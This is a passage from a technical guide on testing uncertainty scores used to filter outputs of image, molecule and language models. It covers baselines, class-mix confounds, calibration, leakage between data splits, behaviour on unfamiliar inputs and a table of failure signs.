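When checks are slow, precision is much easier to measure than recall. The user could check all 100 discarded images and a random 100 of the 900 kept ones. This would give a precision of 0.20, plus or minus about 0.08. But the kept sample would contain only three or four bad images, so the estimated number of bad images the filter missed would be about 30, with a standard error of 15.

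The bootstrap works well for measures without a simple error formula. It draws many samples from the checked outputs, each as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the measure for each sample. Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 draws. For sequence probability on computer programs, they found negative ratios of −0.11 for Llama2 and −0.31 for Llama3. With standard deviations of about 0.08 to 0.09, the true ratio could be zero for Llama2 but not for Llama3.

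In a large sample, a correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to be useful. With 10,000 molecules, as in Seij and colleagues' tests, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant. Their score had a correlation of −0.21 with chemical validity for one model, so the link is real, but whether filtering by the score is worthwhile depends on how strong the correlation is.

Some scores also depend on random draws. Jazbec and colleagues saved computation by using the same five randomly drawn sets of weights for all 12,000 images. Repeating the scoring with five new sets would show how much the ranking depends on which sets were drawn.

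### What the score has to beat

Every comparison should include a random score, because one of the real scores will always rank first, even if all of them are useless. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* included one when it rated scores with the Elo system from chess, treating each dataset and model as a game between two scores. The random score's rating was high on language models without instruction training, which showed that the real scores did poorly there.

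A harder test is to compare the confidence score with a simple feature, such as compressed file size for images, number of atoms for molecules, or length for text. Suppose that discarding the 100 largest files in the worked example catches 15 bad images, while the confidence score catches 20. Both filters were applied to the same images, so the comparison depends on the bad images that only one of them caught. If both caught the same 10, the confidence score caught 10 others and file size caught 5 others. If each of those 15 images was equally likely to be caught by either filter, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so this test doesn't show that the confidence score is better.

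Even scores with similar results can flag different outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared the 10% of answers ranked most uncertain by each of three scores on a set of science questions. By this report's calculation from the paper's figures, semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of their flagged answers, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. Either at least one of the two is a poor guide to the model's errors, or they detect different kinds of error and would work better together. Determining which is true requires labels showing which answers are correct.

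Including an external scorer in the test shows what a user gains by examining the output instead of the generator. If labels are available, a small trained probe is also worth including. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the finished image from early generation steps. By step 10, its rank correlation with quality was 0.79 on the image model FLUX and 0.72 on Qwen-Image. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with two automatic raters. Correlations that high show that the probe closely reproduces the raters' scores, but those scores may not reflect the images' actual quality.

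A comparison of the single-pass score with disagreement should give both methods the same total compute and require the same number of finished outputs. Suppose the user needs 900 images and has enough compute for 6,000 trajectories. A five-network ensemble can generate and score 1,200 images, so the user can discard 25% of them. A single-pass score that adds 25% to the compute for each trajectory allows 4,800 images, so the user can discard 81%. The ensemble might therefore have a higher AUROC but produce a worse final set of 900 images.

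Maps of uncertainty within an image are harder to test. Jazbec and colleagues note that there is no principled way to evaluate them, and that most researchers look at a few examples. One option is to have people outline the faults in a few hundred images, then check whether the map shows higher uncertainty in patches inside the outlines than in equally detailed patches outside them.

### Class mix and lost variety

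A score can appear to detect bad outputs when it only reflects which class they belong to. Suppose half of the 1,000 images show foxes, of which 2% are bad, and half show whistles, of which 8% are bad, giving 50 bad images as in the worked example. A score that rates every whistle as more uncertain than every fox, and is otherwise random, has an AUROC of 0.66. This is as high as in the worked example, even though the score ranks good and bad images at random within each class.

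Within each class, that score's AUROC is 0.5, so measuring classes separately exposes the problem. The same test works within bands of text length or number of atoms. With many classes, there may be too few images in each. Jazbec and colleagues' 12,000 images, for example, cover 1,000 classes, or about 12 per class. Comparing each bad image only with good images of its own class, then pooling the comparisons across classes, solves this. Jazbec and colleagues also generated 128 images each of black swans and Tibetan terriers and looked at the most and least uncertain. This is a good design, but counting the faults would have made it stronger.

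FID after filtering is only an indirect test of the score, partly because filtering can change the class mix. The FID can improve because the filter removed the classes that the generator produces worst, even if it selected images at random within each class. It can also get worse because the remaining images no longer contain the classes in the right proportions. A fairer test uses the score to discard the same share of every class and compares the result with discarding that share of each class at random.

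FID also tends to be higher for smaller sets of images. Lao Beyer and Karaman avoided this problem by using 50,000 images at every filtering level, whether they had discarded 10% or 50%.

The third problem is lost variety, which can raise the FID even when the filter removes bad images, as it did for UA-Flow on CIFAR-10. For images, the user can check generative recall. For crystals, the chemist can count the different chemical formulas that remain and how many of them are missing from the training data. The right comparison is with a random selection of the same size, because any filter removes some formulas.

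### Turning the score into a probability

To get a calibrated probability, the user fits a function that converts the score into the share of bad outputs. A common choice for an uncertainty score $u$ is

$$p(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bu)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to checked outputs. If $b$ is positive, the conversion leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't repair a score that ranks badly. A clearly negative $b$ means that the score is inverted.

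A reliability diagram tests the result on other checked outputs. It groups outputs by their predicted probability of being bad and plots the observed share of bad ones in each group against the average predicted probability. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. In the worked example, the correct probabilities of a bad image are 20% for the 100 least confident images and 3.3% for the rest. A score that assigns 60% and 5% ranks the images the same way but overstates the risk in the first group threefold.

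The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. Here it is $0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.017$, or about 0.055. The average is small even though the probability is wrong by 40 percentage points for the tenth of images that matter most. A score that states 5% for every image would have an error of zero but be useless for filtering, because it gives every image the same rank. Calibration and ranking therefore need separate tests.

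Small groups can also mislead. If a group contains three checked images and none is bad, the observed share of bad images is 0%, but three images are too few to show that such images are always good. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) discusses an estimate that adds one imaginary good case and one imaginary bad case. With $s$ bad outputs among $n$, the estimate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is 20% for the group of three. For 20 bad images among 100 it is 20.6%, so the added cases make little difference once enough images have been checked.

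### Scores that learn from labels

Some scores come from models trained with labels, such as the classifiers that de Kruiff and colleagues trained on the variances along a trajectory. A flexible classifier can memorize the outputs it trains on, so good results on those outputs are not evidence that it will work on new ones.

The same problem arises without any training if a user tries many versions of a score and reports the best. With 50 bad outputs among 1,000, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 20 useless, unrelated scores will have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. Each different choice of which trajectory steps to add up, or which end of the ranking to discard, counts as another version.

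The safe method uses one set of outputs to fit the score, a second to choose between versions, and a third to test the chosen version once. If that leaves too few bad outputs in each set, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. It splits the outputs into, say, five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Any choice between versions has to use only the four training parts.

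Related outputs should stay in the same part. If a chemist puts two near-identical crystals in different parts, the classifier can recognize the second from the first. Images made from the same prompt should also stay together, because the classifier could otherwise learn that the prompt is hard without learning anything about the individual images.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A test on familiar prompts or materials doesn't show how the score behaves on unfamiliar ones. Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on three synthetic classification problems. All six were reasonably well calibrated on data like the training data, but none of the deep-learning methods, which included an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, consistently signaled a lack of evidence on data far from the training data. They point out that overall measures of calibration mostly reflect the familiar cases, because there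 are many more of them.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes two tests that need no quality labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as questions that the accompanying text can't answer. The other checks whether uncertainty rises as more of the words in a story are shuffled. Dividing the uncertainty score by answer length improved results in the shuffling test but worsened them in nearly all the others, so a method that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another.

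These tests have the same weakness as the fox and whistle examples, because a score can be higher for every unfamiliar prompt and still be useless for choosing between two images made from the same prompt. The user therefore also needs quality labels for some outputs generated from the new inputs. For image models, unusual combinations of familiar attributes are a good place to start. For crystal models, a good start is a chemical family that was missing from the original test.

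Calibration can fail under a shift even if the ranking doesn't. Suppose the generator in the worked example now gets harder prompts and 20% of its images are bad, while the score separates good and bad images as well as before. The AUROC is still 0.66, but the share of bad images rises from 20% to 54% in one group and from 3.3% to 14% in the other. Checking a small random sample of new outputs is enough to notice this and adjust the probabilities.

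### After the score is in use

Selecting outputs by a score can weaken the score's link with quality. If a user discards the lowest-scoring tenth, the original test still describes the result fairly well. If the user keeps only the most confident image out of 1,000, the test is a poor guide because it contained hardly any images with such extreme scores. For example, when Karczewski and colleagues searched for the most likely images, they found blurry images and cartoons.

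Steering is riskier because it changes the outputs specifically to improve the score. Suppose 3.3% of the images below some uncertainty threshold are bad before steering. After steering, all images fall below the threshold, but 5% of them are bad. Steering has then lowered the uncertainty without removing any faults. The only way to detect this is to check steered images with a label that was not used for steering, and to compare them with unsteered images from the same seeds.

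A running filter also affects which labels the user collects. People tend to check only the outputs they plan to use, which are the ones the filter let through, so they would never notice if an update to the generator made the filter discard good outputs. Checking a few random discards from every batch solves this.

The bad outputs that the filter missed are also worth examining. Chen and colleagues recommend testing scores separately on errors a model makes with high confidence, since an average over all outputs can hide them. In the worked example, these errors would be among the 30 bad images that the filter kept. If most of those images have the same fault, such as an extra finger, a separate detector for that fault may help more than a better confidence score.

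### Signs of failure

An inverted score is easy to overlook in the AUPRC. If all 50 bad images in the worked example ranked last, the AUPRC would be 0.026, which looks close to the chance level of 0.05. The AUROC would be 0, which is clearly below its chance level of 0.5.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC clearly below the share of the target class, or AUROC below 0.5 | The score is inverted, or the chance level comes from a different model's outputs | Recompute the chance level, then reverse the score and test it on new outputs |
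| Good AUROC overall, about 0.5 within each class | The score detects the class | Rank outputs within classes |
| File size, atom count or length does equally well | The score measures clutter or size | Compare outputs of similar size, or use the simple feature |
| The result changes a lot with a different judge or threshold | The score and one label share a bias | Average over several judges, or find an exact check |
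| The ranking changes when the scoring is repeated | Too few runs, masks or probes | Use more of them, or rank only groups of outputs |
| FID improves but the checked bad share doesn't | The filter changed the mix of classes | Discard the same share of each class |
| Precision rises but FID gets worse | The filter removed too much variety | Discard less |
| Good ranking, wrong probabilities | The conversion is poor, or bad outputs have become more or less common | Refit the probabilities on recent checks |
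| Excellent results on the fitting data, chance level on new data | Memorization, or related outputs in both sets | Keep related outputs together and test again |
| Scores improve after steering but the bad share doesn't | Steering exploits errors in the score | Steer less, and judge the results with an independent label |
| Bad outputs remain among the most confident | The model has learned the error as normal | Add an outside check for that error |
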